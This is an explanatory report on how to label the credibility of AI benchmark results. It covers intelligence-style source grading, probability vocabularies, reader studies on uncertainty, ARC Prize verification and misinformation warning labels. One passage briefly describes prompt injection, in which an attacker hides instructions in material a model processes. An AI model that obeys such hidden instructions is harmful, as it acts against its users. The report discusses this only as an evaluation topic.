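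In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (2022), Aslett, Guess and colleagues tested the extension in a randomised trial in the summer of 2020. They offered some participants in an online survey an incentive to install it and compared them with a control group. The survey's second wave had 3,337 participants, and 968 people also shared their browsing data. In the treatment group, 95% had the extension running at the first check, and 80% had it running both then and at another check in the last week.

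On average, the shields had no detectable effect on how much news people read from unreliable or reliable outlets, on their belief in popular false claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, or on their trust in the media. The trial could detect effects as small as about 9% of a standard deviation for browsing and 6.5% for attitudes.

One reason may be that most participants already read good sources, so they rarely visited the outlets that a red shield might have put them off. In the weeks before the trial, more than 65% of those who shared their browsing data had not visited any unreliable news sites. Their news averaged 87.6 out of 100 on NewsGuard's scale.

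Aslett and colleagues also looked separately at the tenth of participants with the poorest news sources. This group's average reliability score rose by 5.4% during the trial and by 8.6% in the two weeks after NewsGuard began to charge for the extension and the shields disappeared. The researchers think people may have learned over time which outlets to avoid.

The result could also be due to chance, because the group contained only about 97 people, divided between treatment and control, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. They call the result suggestive. They found no significant effects among older people, Republicans or people with weak digital skills, who were also more likely to see unreliable news.

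The trial applies only partly to AI results, because it measured reading habits and beliefs about the news, not whether people discounted a particular figure. News readers can also switch to another outlet, while a reader who wants a certain model's score often has only the developer's. Still, in earlier experiments that showed people a single mock article with an expert rating beside it, the rating could change how true the article seemed. The weaker effects in real browsing are a reason to expect less from Admiralty-style labels than the results of Kelly and colleagues suggest.

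### One probability or two grades

Irwin and Mandel want intelligence services to replace their present rigid, all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines suited to the context. They argue that such scales "mask rather than effectively guide subjectivity". A rating of B2 looks like a measurement, but another rater could reasonably have chosen C3. They suggest, among other things, a list of questions for analysts to ask themselves when they evaluate information.

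Samet argued for replacing the code with a single numerical probability that the report is true, with the rater taking everything into account, including the source's record. The captains in his study already relied mainly on the code's number, which grades the claim, and 24 of the 37 said they could not truly judge the two grades independently. A probability also allows finer distinctions than the code's five usable grades, since the captains' average estimates for neighbouring grades were about 17 percentage points apart. Finally, speakers of different languages can understand "70%" in the same way, but they may translate "usually reliable" differently.

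Others can also check probabilities against outcomes. If a rater gives each of a hundred AI scores a 70% chance of being correct, outside tests should eventually support about seventy of them. "Probably true" can't be checked this way until someone decides what number it stands for. However, Samet expected "formidable problems" in getting raters to produce probabilities that would pass such a test.

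A single probability doesn't show why a claim is in doubt. A 60% could describe a surprising claim from a trusted developer or a modest claim from an unknown one. The most useful next step for the first is to re-run the test, while for the second it may be enough to check whether the company's earlier scores held up. Separate grades also make corrections easier. If a developer is found to have misreported its results for years, anyone who kept the letter grades for sources can find the claims whose credibility rested on its reputation.

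Samet wanted to keep records of each source's reliability, both to decide which sources to use and to have a best estimate when there was no other evidence. Icard also uses both grades but treats them unequally. In his system, the rater reaches a single credibility score for the message by starting with the credibility of the claim and adjusting it for the reliability of the source, which is closer to how officers seem to think. He also considers a simpler version with three levels on each scale, because experiments suggest that people tend to merge the six levels into three.

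These proposals are compatible, since an evaluator could publish a probability and give the two grades beside it as the main reasons for it. Readers in a hurry would have a single figure, and readers who disagreed with it could see whether they disagreed about the developer or the evidence. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers of AI results would understand such a label better than the original code.

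### What breaks when the source is an AI developer

An intelligence service may receive reports from the same informant for years and learn which were true. Few of an AI developer's claims are checked this way, because a second party seldom reports a score for the same model and benchmark. A rater who applied the scales strictly would have to give many developers an F (reliability cannot be judged), at least for some kinds of claim.

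Even the fictional developer's record of ten matches in ten re-runs is less informative than it looks. If a proportion q of its scores were wrong, the chance that ten randomly chosen scores would all hold up is

(1 − q)¹⁰

This comes to 5% when q is about 26%, so the record cannot rule out, at the usual standard of evidence, that a quarter of the developer's scores are wrong. To rule out an error rate above 5%, the developer would need 59 matches in a row. Real checks are also far from random, because outsiders mostly re-run cheap, public tests.

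A single letter grade also averages over everything a company reports, though the company may be reliable about some things and not others. Developers' scores for their own models on GPQA Diamond have mostly proved accurate, but this is weak evidence for the accuracy of the scores they publish for rivals' models or for private tests of dangerous capabilities, where their incentives differ.

To address the same problem with informants, Samet suggested keeping separate reliability ratings for different categories of information. The fictional developer might then get a B for its scores on public question-and-answer tests and an F for its private safety tests. But each rating would be based on fewer past claims. If only three of the ten re-runs concerned coding agents, three matches would be compatible with an error rate of up to 63% on such tests.

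The source is not always clear. When a developer's system card summarises an outside evaluator's findings, the evaluator ran the test but the developer chose what to report. A careful rater would grade the evaluator's full report if there is one. If there isn't, the rater should consider the developer's record as well as the evaluator's, because the developer may summarise even a reliable evaluator's findings inaccurately.

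The number scale has a different weakness, which is that readers can mistake repetition for confirmation. Suppose four news sites report the fictional developer's 80% on the day of the announcement, all from the same press release. NATO's definition of a 1 requires certainty that the information came from a different source, so the four stories add nothing and the claim remains a 3. A reader who treated the announcement and the stories as five independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would move from even odds to 243 to 1, a probability of more than 99%, when the correct odds are still 3 to 1.

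Repetition is harder to spot in technical reports, where developers often copy scores for rivals' models from elsewhere. The same score can appear in several companies' tables although only one team ran the test. Before giving a 1, a rater has to trace each figure back to a run of the model.

Even a real second run may confirm less than readers suppose. CAIS came close to OpenAI's scores on SWE-Bench Pro, but the benchmark had many broken tasks. The claim that a model scored 57.7% on the benchmark could therefore deserve a much better credibility number than the claim that it can do 57.7% of such programming work. Raters need to write down which claim they are grading, and anyone who quotes the rating should include that claim.

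The definitions of 3, 4 and 5 also depend on whether a claim fits the known behaviour of its subject. Developers often announce a score because it is higher than any before it. A rater who compared such scores only with past ones would mark both real and exaggerated breakthroughs as doubtful. Comparing them with the recent rate of improvement would be fairer, though a sudden advance would still look improbable until someone else measured it.

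A developer would see a published grade at once and could object to it, whereas an informant is unlikely to see the grade that an intelligence officer gives him. An evaluator that relied on that developer for early access to its next model would have an obvious reason to avoid a dispute by settling on B2 ("usually reliable" source, "probably true" claim).

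## Words for probability and confidence

The Admiralty Code labels a rating of 2 "probably true" but gives no probability for it, so two readers can accept the label and still hold quite different beliefs about how likely the claim is. Intelligence agencies have long struggled with this problem. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent used a US estimate of the chances of an invasion of Yugoslavia in 1951 to show how ambiguous wording can mislead leaders. Many organisations now tie each word on a fixed list to a range of probabilities. AI evaluators could do the same when they write that a model is "likely" to have a skill, or that contamination is "unlikely" to explain a score.

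### One word, several ranges

US intelligence agencies follow a directive on analytic standards, ICD 203, which has a seven-step probability scale from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). NATO, the UN's climate panel and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) have their own scales. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, give the ranges for ICD 203, and Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, gives those for the other scales.

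| Scale | "Unlikely" | Middle term | "Likely" | Next term up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 | 20–45% | 45–55% | 55–80% | "Very likely", 80–95% |
| NATO | 10–40% | 40–60% | 60–90% | "Highly likely", over 90% |
| UN climate panel | 0–33% | 33–66% | 66–100% | "Very likely", 90–100% |
| EFSA | 10–33% | 33–66% | 66–90% | "Very likely", 90–95% |

The UK's intelligence agencies take the same approach, with terms and ranges of their own.

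Suppose an evaluator writes, "The model is likely to complete this task without help." If the evaluator's probability is 58%, "likely" is correct under ICD 203, but the other three scales use their middle term, such as "even chance". At 85%, "likely" is correct on those three scales, but ICD 203 uses "very likely". At 97%, "likely" is correct only on the climate panel's scale, where it includes everything that "very likely" covers. Readers who don't know which scale the evaluator used can conclude only that the probability is between 55% and 100%.

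The scales also differ at the bottom, which matters for tests of dangerous capabilities. The climate panel and EFSA both have a term for probabilities below 1%, but the lowest range in ICD 203 starts at 1%. An institute that put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 50,000 would have no ICD 203 term for it. The lowest term, "almost no chance", would suggest a risk at least 500 times as large.

A list of approved words doesn't stop writers from using others. Teigen points out that the climate panel's reports repeatedly use "can" and "could", which have no defined range.

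### Whether readers take the intended meaning

Budescu and colleagues tested the climate panel's scale on members of the public, according to *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019). Participants read eight sentences from the panel's reports, such as one saying that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent, and estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some had a link to a table of the probability range for each term, while others saw the range in brackets after the term. Participants with the link opened the table only about one time in eight. Their answers agreed with the panel's definitions 27% of the time, compared with 40% for those who saw the range in brackets.

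Another study by the same team included a group that saw only the words. Participants' best estimates fell within the panel's ranges 21% of the time with words alone, 19% with a separate table and 30% with the number beside the word. On average, participants took "likely" to mean 54% and "unlikely" to mean 44%, a difference of only 10 percentage points.

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ICD 203, whose ranges don't overlap. They randomly assigned 924 people, more than half of them from Australia, to one of four formats. One group saw only the words, a second could click on a link to the table, a third could hover over the word to see its range, and the fourth saw the range in brackets. Everyone read eight sentences from US intelligence reports and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability the authors had in mind.

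One measure of agreement is how often the best estimate falls within the official range. Another compares the whole of the reader's range with the official one. Wintle and colleagues divided the part that the two ranges share by the total span they cover. Mandel and Irwin argue that this unfairly penalises precise readers. If a reader takes "likely" to mean 60–75%, that is entirely consistent with ICD 203's 55–80%, but the reader's score is only

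(75 − 60)/(80 − 55) = 60%

Mandel and Irwin instead calculated how much of the reader's own range lies within the official one. By this measure the reader scores 100%. Someone who answers 70–90% scores 50%, because half of that range lies above 80%. The original measure gives that answer 29%. The re-analysis also left out 190 cases in which a participant's lowest estimate was above the highest, whereas Wintle and colleagues had reordered the estimates.

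| Format | Best estimate in range, original (%) | Best estimate in range, re-analysis (%) | Overlap, original (%) | Overlap, re-analysis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 59 | 60 | 32 | 51 |
| Link to a table | 64 | 67 | 39 | 60 |
| Range on mouse-over | 65 | 68 | 40 | 60 |
| Range beside the word | 82 | 83 | 66 | 82 |

The fairer measure raises every overlap score but doesn't change the main result. Compared with words alone, a link to the table improves overlap by about 9 points, and a range beside the word improves it by about 31.

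The link did little, partly because only 47% of those who had it opened the table, and on average they did so for two of the eight sentences. Most readers will probably miss definitions that evaluators put in an appendix.

The high agreement for brackets shows that people notice a number in front of them, but not that they would use it when making a decision. The researchers asked participants what the authors meant by "likely" while the answer, 55–80%, was on the screen beside the word. Even then, about one best estimate in six fell outside the range.

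Participants had the most trouble with "unlikely". In the re-analysis, 55% of best estimates for that word were in range, compared with 71% for "likely". This is a particular concern for AI safety claims, which often take the form "the model is unlikely to provide serious help with a weapon". *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* cites earlier evidence that people infer higher probabilities from the same words when the outcome is severe. Readers might therefore take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about weapons than in one about mathematics.

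Mandel and Irwin also describe their later experiment, which used NATO's scale and had 1,202 participants. Agreement was better when participants saw a range, with or without the word, than when they saw the word alone. With words alone, the median best estimate was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", although participants had seen the scale moments before. The forecast was about whether half of a group of civilians would survive, so the word "half" may have led some participants to answer 50%.

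Despite these results, Mandel and Irwin are cautious about putting ranges in brackets, because readers may mistake the definition of a word for an estimate. An analyst who writes "likely (55–80%)" means only that the probability lies in that band. The analyst's own range might be narrower, such as 60–65%, or might cross into the next word's band, such as 75–85%. Readers of AI results have even more numbers to confuse. In the sentence "The model is likely (55–80%) to score above 75% on new questions", the first two percentages define a word and the third is a score. If a confidence interval for the score follows, few readers will keep all of them apart. Mandel and Irwin suggest giving only a range, without the word, so that the range can represent the analyst's actual estimate.

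### Probability and confidence

A probability expresses how likely a claim is to be true, while a confidence level expresses how good the basis for that judgement is. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at 50%, but new tosses should change the second person's estimate much more. Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, explains that intelligence agencies use separate scales for the two, with probability words tied to numerical ranges and ordered confidence levels. She warns that decision-makers may misunderstand how the scales are related.

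There is evidence that both analysts and lay readers confuse confidence with probability. In experiments, words such as "low confidence" changed where experts and non-experts placed their estimates more than how wide a range they gave. These words should mainly affect the width, because an estimate based on weak evidence can be too low as easily as too high. About a quarter of the experts and more than half of the non-experts also gave incoherent numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" when other tasks came between the question about their best estimate and the questions about its limits.

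Writers also confuse probability with confidence. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, cites a finding by Friedman and Zeckhauser that US analysts used probability words to express confidence in their conclusions. A reader who sees "likely" in such a report cannot tell whether the analyst has good evidence for a probability of 65% or weak evidence for a higher one. Grammar adds to the confusion. Teigen describes a study in which people said they were "70% certain" that someone would win a race but said "it is 60% certain" about the same outcome. An evaluator who writes "we are 70% confident" may therefore hold the same belief as one who writes "there is a 60% chance".

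Suppose an institute runs one short test with a faulty harness and reports that a model can carry out a dangerous task as "likely, low confidence". ICD 203 defines "likely" as 55–80%, but the phrase doesn't show how much the judgement might change. Some readers will lower the estimate slightly, to 50%, because of the low confidence, while others will take 55–80% as the full extent of the uncertainty.

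The institute could instead write "60%, range 30 to 85" and explain that it plans a better test, after which its estimate will be 85% if the model succeeds and 30% if it fails. For these figures to be consistent, the present estimate has to equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each result is. If q is the chance that the model succeeds,

0.85q + 0.30(1 − q) = 0.60

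which gives a q of about 55%. The institute therefore expects the better test to go either way, with success slightly more likely.

Now suppose the institute will restrict the model if the probability reaches 70%, and so would leave it unrestricted at 60%. The better test could change that decision, so it may be worth its cost. If the institute had strong evidence and wrote "60%, range 55 to 65", neither test result would bring the probability to 70%, so the test could not change the decision. The best estimate is 60% in both cases, and only the range shows whether more testing could affect the decision.

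A numerical range can be as unclear as a word if the publisher doesn't explain what it covers. "30 to 85" could mean the possible results of one more test, the spread of opinion among five experts or a formal 90% interval. The publisher needs to state which it means, and can use the same sentence to describe a weakness in the evidence, such as a faulty test harness.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

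Evaluators may worry that readers will stop trusting them if they publish a range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which the effect on trust depended largely on how the text expressed the uncertainty.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text containing an official figure on unemployment, global temperature or the number of tigers in India. One group saw only the figure. A second also saw a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000" for an unemployment figure of 1,484,000. A third saw the figure with a statement that there was "some uncertainty" and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". The verbal statement reduced trust in the figure by 0.75 standard deviations compared with the figure alone. The range reduced it by 0.17, which was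 not statistically significant.

Van der Bles and colleagues then combined this experiment with three others, including one on migration, a more contested subject. All effects are in standard deviations.

| Form of uncertainty | Effect on perceived uncertainty | Effect on trust in the number | Effect on trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal statement | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

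In the experiments that tested it, putting "estimated" or "around" before a figure didn't make readers see the figure as more uncertain.

The team also ran a field experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on the labour market. Some saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, some "an estimated 3.9%" and others "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range noticed the uncertainty, but the range had no significant effect on their trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist. These readers already had a high opinion of the statisticians, so people who distrust AI companies might react differently.

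Later work supports the main result. For *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" made the figure seem only slightly less trustworthy, if at all, and did not change how trustworthy its source seemed. Saying the figure was uncertain without giving a range made both seem less trustworthy. A second study of 2,309 people in the UK found that a range also had minimal effect when the statistics were forecasts. Kerr and colleagues cite one conflicting study, in which people who saw a range for future Covid-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than those who saw a single number.

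In these experiments, "It could be somewhat higher or lower" differs from a range in two ways: it uses words, and it leaves out the size of the uncertainty. The results therefore don't show that words in general reduce trust more than numbers do. A reader who learns only that a figure may be wrong has good reason to trust it less. This is a reason for evaluators to state the size of the uncertainty wherever possible. "80% (95% confidence interval 74% to 86%)" should reduce trust less than "80%, though results may vary", and it gives the reader more information.

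Evaluators may still be tempted to understate the range. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* reports that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones. In one of van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, halving the range or using a milder phrase slightly raised trust, but the size of the stated uncertainty did not significantly affect how uncertain people thought the figure was. Without context, readers may not know whether a range is wide. An AI report could help by saying when the gap between two models is smaller than the margin of error.

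Evaluators also need to describe errors that push a score in one direction, such as contamination and refusals. EFSA has used plus and minus signs in tables to show the direction of each source of uncertainty. Its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that members of the public in a focus group found such a table confusing and thought the signs cancelled out. Readers of a similar table for an AI benchmark might conclude that a plus for contamination and a minus for refusals left the score about right, even if contamination had added ten points and refusals had removed one.

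The choice between words and numbers can also affect an expert's credibility once the outcome is known. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked 258 people to imagine following a financial adviser's forecast about a stock. For a low probability, the adviser said either that the stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially or that it had "about a 20% chance" of doing so. Participants found the adviser who had used the number more credible when the stock rose anyway, but preferred the one who had used the word when it fell. The format made no difference when the adviser said "likely" or "about a 70% chance".

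Collins and Mandel's explanation is that readers also take "unlikely" as advice not to buy, and judge that advice by its result. "A 20% chance" draws attention to the possibility that the stock will rise. Similarly, an official may read "the model is unlikely to help an attacker" as a recommendation to allow its release. Collins and Mandel suggest that experts use numbers for forecasts and separate, reasoned arguments for advice. An evaluator could put the chance of serious help at 20%, then discuss whether that is low enough for release. The official could accept the estimate and still disagree with the recommendation.

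### Risk words in AI system cards

Developers' reports often use words that look like grades of probability but have some other basis. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines how companies turn test results into such words. In the system card for GPT-4o, an older model, OpenAI scored the model "Medium" for persuasion. Below the label, OpenAI explained that the model's persuasive abilities "marginally" crossed from low risk into medium. Only its text crossed the threshold, and OpenAI classified its voice as low risk. Samadi notes that people may repeat the category more readily than the qualification. A reader who sees only "Medium" would not know that the evidence was mixed or that the model was close to the threshold.

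OpenAI had fixed the thresholds for this test in advance, so the label "Medium" had a definition, but it did not correspond to a range of probabilities, such as a 30–60% chance that the model would be misused. Other definitions leave more to judgement. Samadi explains that under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the company uses both test results and a holistic view of all the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. In its equivalent policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold, and it requires an argument for safety instead.

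Risk labels such as "low" and "medium" suit a company's internal rules, because crossing a threshold triggers certain safeguards. They are less useful to outsiders who want to know the probability of harm. "Risk" usually combines how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so a 1% chance of a disaster and a 50% chance of a minor fraud could both be "medium". If a developer moves its assessment from "very low" to "low", readers can't tell how much the risk has risen. The probability might have gone from 0.1% to 0.2%, or from 1% to 10%, and the outcome might also have become more severe.

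A single word is even harder to interpret when a model has safeguards, because the test may have been run with or without them. Samadi notes that the system card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives both results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model is processing. A report that said only "low risk" would leave readers unsure whether the model itself was safe or depended on safeguards that might fail.

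The phrase "cannot rule out" is vaguer than any of these labels. Teigen lists "it cannot be ruled out" among expressions that are too indeterminate to be useful. Suppose a developer writes that it cannot rule out that its model could plan a serious cyberattack. The sentence is true whether the probability is 1% or 90%. It can still support a sensible decision, since a company might reasonably add safeguards whenever its tests fail to show that a danger is absent. But a journalist may report that the model is probably dangerous, while an investor may take the same words as routine caution.

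The developer could make the claim much clearer without revealing anything hazardous: "The model passed our screening test, which many harmless models also pass. We put the chance that it could plan such an attack at 25%, with a range of 10% to 50%, and expect a harder test to narrow that range." Readers would know what prompted the warning and how seriously the company took it, and they could compare the estimate with the next one.

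### The case for words

Some judgements are too imprecise to express as a number. Teigen gives the example of a doctor who finds it easier and more adequate to tell a patient that flu is "likely" than to come up with 70%. Dhami notes that people generally prefer words to express their own uncertainty, particularly when it comes from incomplete knowledge, because words are easier and more natural. An evaluator who has spent four days with an unfamiliar model has incomplete knowledge of it, and a figure such as 63% would suggest a calculation that nobody made. Listeners usually prefer numbers, but Teigen reports that this preference weakens when the probability is not known precisely.

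Words can also carry information that a number leaves out. "It is possible" draws attention to what might happen, and "it is doubtful" to what might not, even when both imply the same probability. "I am uncertain" attributes the doubt to the speaker's lack of knowledge, while "it is uncertain" attributes it to the world. These differences are useful in a full explanation, but Collins and Mandel's work shows that they can also make an estimate sound like advice the speaker didn't intend to give.

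The objection that numbers suggest false precision applies mainly to single figures. An evaluator with little evidence can write "between 20% and 70%", which is as loose as most words and easier to interpret. The argument for words is stronger when the claim itself is vague. A probability that a model "shows early signs of strategic thinking" isn't meaningful until someone defines what would count as a sign. Without that definition, it is more honest to describe the observations in words than to attach a percentage or a term such as "likely" to the claim.

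People can check numerical probabilities against outcomes and so learn from their errors. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found that national security officials were overconfident in their judgements of uncertainty, even though they had strong incentives to be accurate. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Mandel and Irwin cite research in which intelligence analysts' forecasts were substantially underconfident. AI evaluators might err in either direction, and nobody could tell which if they recorded their judgements only as "likely" or "cannot rule out".

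A Canadian intelligence unit found a compromise that reduces the risk of confusing the definition of a probability word with an estimate. Wintle and colleagues recount that between 2004 and 2011 its analysts wrote sentences such as "It is very unlikely (1/10)" that a country will launch an offensive war in the coming months. They gave a single value out of ten instead of the whole range covered by the word, and tenths look less calculated than percentages. Some analysts resisted at first because they feared readers would think they had measured the probabilities scientifically. The unit reported that they got used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgements behind them.

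## "Verified" marks and "unverified" notices

A leaderboard, which ranks models by score, may have room only for the number and a small label beside it, not for the sentence or two needed to give an estimate with its range and the reasons for it. A "verified" mark means that someone other than the result's author has checked it, and an "unverified" notice means that nobody independent has. Either label can also change what readers believe about nearby unlabelled results.

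### How a score earns the ARC Prize badge

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation maintains the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks. When it announced its verification programme, the foundation explained that companies were citing ARC-AGI scores in product launches and fundraising, although scores from different testers often weren't comparable. The foundation's *Official Testing Policy* describes how a model gets a verified score.

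The foundation first chooses which models to test. A company that sells access to its model must have gross revenue above $10 million a month, because the foundation thinks a large customer base pushes a company to build a model that works generally and not just on the test. The foundation also says it is too small to test everything, so a missing badge may mean only that the company is small or that the foundation had other priorities.

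Staff then run the model on tasks that the public cannot see. They set the reasoning level and token limit in open-source testing software, and by default the model gets no extra tools. The score comes from a single run, which may cost no more than $10,000. The foundation publishes the model's answers to the public tasks, along with their cost and duration, and for ARC-AGI-3 it also publishes replays of each task. If a model is unreleased when the foundation tests it, the results must appear within 30 days of its release.

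The foundation calls these hidden tasks "semi-private" because staff must send them to the servers of the company running the model. Companies must agree not to keep the data, but the foundation accepts that some tasks may leak over time. It releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year and watches the gap between scores on public and hidden tasks for signs of leaks. It reserves a more closely guarded set for its prize competition.

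Developers who don't meet the revenue rule can submit results to a separate Community Leaderboard, where the results get a light review and, by default, are not verified. The foundation's board may select an exceptional open-source entry for a full check. Staff read the code, swap in the hidden tasks and run the system. They accept the hidden-task score if it is within 10 percentage points of the public-task score on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The limits differ because the public and hidden sets are closer in difficulty in some versions than in others.

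A badge therefore means the foundation measured the score itself, on hidden tasks and in a documented set-up. This rules out some common problems, such as developers publishing only their best run, and makes contamination much less likely. But the badge doesn't reduce the margin of error. If the fictional developer's 80% on 200 questions had a badge, its confidence interval would still run from 74% to 86%. The badge also doesn't show whether the puzzles measure the kind of intelligence readers care about.

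The rules for displaying the badge cover its size and require it to appear only beside verified scores, but they don't require a date or the name of the harness, which a reader would want to know. The harness can matter a great deal, since the foundation tests some models on ARC-AGI-3 in two different harnesses. Only the makers of verified systems may display the badge, so a journalist who quotes a score has to describe its status in words.

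### Who checks the checker

An academic panel oversees the programme. The launch announcement named four members and said they would audit the verification process. The policy now names three: Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra. According to the policy, the panel gives a "high-level review" of the foundation's approach and does not review every result, so the badge does not mean that the panel has approved a particular score.

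The foundation also takes money from companies whose models it scores. It announced donations from five AI laboratories on the same day as the badge, and it accepts free computing and model access. Its safeguards are stricter than those in many arrangements between developers and evaluators. It discloses all donors, gives them no access to hidden tasks, and does not let them edit or delay results. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a laboratory, including a pending job, must withdraw from decisions about that laboratory's models. The employment question in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, does not cover pending jobs.

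Outsiders can repeat a test on the public tasks, but only a small circle can re-run the hidden ones, and the foundation chooses between models largely at its own discretion. It also needs each company to agree not to keep the hidden tasks, so a company could avoid a verified score by refusing. Readers still have to trust the foundation instead of the developer, which is an improvement for most of them because the foundation doesn't sell the model.

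### Other marks, and how many results could carry one

Other publishers state who measured a score instead of marking it with a badge. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, so a single statement can cover every score in those tables. Readers still need to know when each score was measured, because Epoch AI sometimes changes its harness, as it did for SWE-bench Verified. Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards combine results from many publishers, so they have to identify the source of each result.

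The share of results with a mark varies by source. ARC Prize has checked every score on its Verified Leaderboard, but checks scores on its Community Leaderboard only by exception. Among the published results that Reuel and colleagues collected, at most 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs could carry a mark meaning "a second party has also measured this". More could carry a looser mark meaning "someone other than the developer measured this", because for some pairs the only reporter is an outside tester.

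With marks this rare, most of what a labelling scheme does to readers' beliefs concerns the results without one.

### Warning tags and the items without them

Most of the evidence on such effects comes from research on false news. After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began tagging some false stories "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested this tag on 5,271 Americans, who each rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. A control group saw no tags, while the other participants saw the tag on six of the false headlines and no tag on the remaining 18 headlines.

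On a scale from 0 to 1, participants gave the tagged headlines an average accuracy rating of 0.187, compared with 0.220 for false headlines in the control group. But people who saw some tags rated the untagged headlines as more accurate than the control group did, with averages of 0.229 versus 0.220 for false headlines and 0.542 versus 0.530 for true ones. Pennycook and colleagues call this the implied truth effect, and it was about a third as large as the effect of the warning. Some readers apparently assumed that fact-checkers had examined the untagged headlines and found nothing wrong, and 21.5% of the participants who were asked directly said so.

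The assumption can be reasonable. Suppose a reader starts with a probability p that a headline is true and thinks there is a chance c that fact-checkers have examined it. If the checkers make no mistakes and tag every false headline they find, then

P(true | no tag) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

With p and c both at 50%, the missing tag raises the probability that the headline is true to 67%. If the reader thinks checkers examine only one headline in fifty, the probability rises only to 50.5%. Pennycook and colleagues use a fuller model that allows for checkers' mistakes and also predicts an implied truth effect. It predicts that the effect will disappear if checkers also tag the headlines they find to be true, because a missing tag then means only that nobody has checked the headline.

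They tested this prediction in a second experiment, with 1,568 social media users who said they were willing to share political content. Participants read that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, and learned what a missing label meant in their group. The first group saw no labels. The second saw a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and the third saw those stamps plus a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true headlines. The table gives the percentage of headlines that participants said they would consider sharing.

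| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1 | 13.7 |
| False, unstamped | 29.8 | 36.2 | 26.9 |
| True, unstamped | 40.9 | 44.5 | 35.2 |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0 |

The "FALSE" stamp nearly halved sharing of the headlines that had it, but sharing of unstamped false headlines rose by 6.4 percentage points. With both stamps in use, the increase disappeared. The percentage of participants who thought unstamped headlines had passed a check also fell, from 38.3% to 16.0%.

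People in the "FALSE"-only group had good reason to trust unstamped headlines more, because 16 of the 20 they saw were true. That is 80%, as the formula predicts when p is 50% and c is 75%. The inference was sensible for unstamped headlines as a group, but it also led people to put more trust in the four false ones that had escaped a stamp.

If only a few false items get a warning, the harm can outweigh the benefit. Let t be the share of false headlines that get a stamp. Using the changes in the table, the average change in the sharing of false headlines, in percentage points, is

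−13.7t + 6.4(1 − t)

which is zero when t is about 32%. Below that, the stamps would increase the sharing of false headlines overall. Pennycook and colleagues also put the threshold at about a third. But the calculation assumes that the implied truth effect stays the same size as stamps become rarer, and by their own model it should shrink if readers know that few headlines get checked.

### How well the evidence on warnings holds up

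Later research mostly supports the direct effect of warnings. Martel and Rand reviewed the literature in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (2023) and concluded that labels reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread, though how much depends on the label's design and the content it is attached to. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), they combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. On average, warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing by 24.7%. Among people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

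These are relative reductions. Measured the same way, the modest "Disputed" tag in Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment reduced accuracy ratings by 15%, and the red stamp in their second reduced sharing by 46%. The difference may be partly because one experiment asked about accuracy and the other about sharing, but the visibility of the label probably matters too. Pennycook and colleagues suspect that many people in the first experiment didn't notice the tag or didn't understand it.

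Bingbing Zhang of the University of Iowa studied two kinds of Twitter warning on misinformation about immigration and found no direct effect on how credible people thought the post was or whether they intended to share it. Evidence on how much the issuer of a warning matters is mixed, according to *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), though in one experiment it cites, labels from fact-checkers discouraged sharing more than labels from news media, the public or AI.

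The direction of these effects probably carries over to AI results better than their size does. The false headlines were complete fabrications, while a doubtful AI score may be only a few points too high. Participants judged single headlines in a survey and said what they would share, whereas an official or a buyer may study a table for some time. Most of the false posts in the 21 combined experiments had a warning, so the results are weak evidence about a leaderboard where outsiders have checked only a handful of scores.

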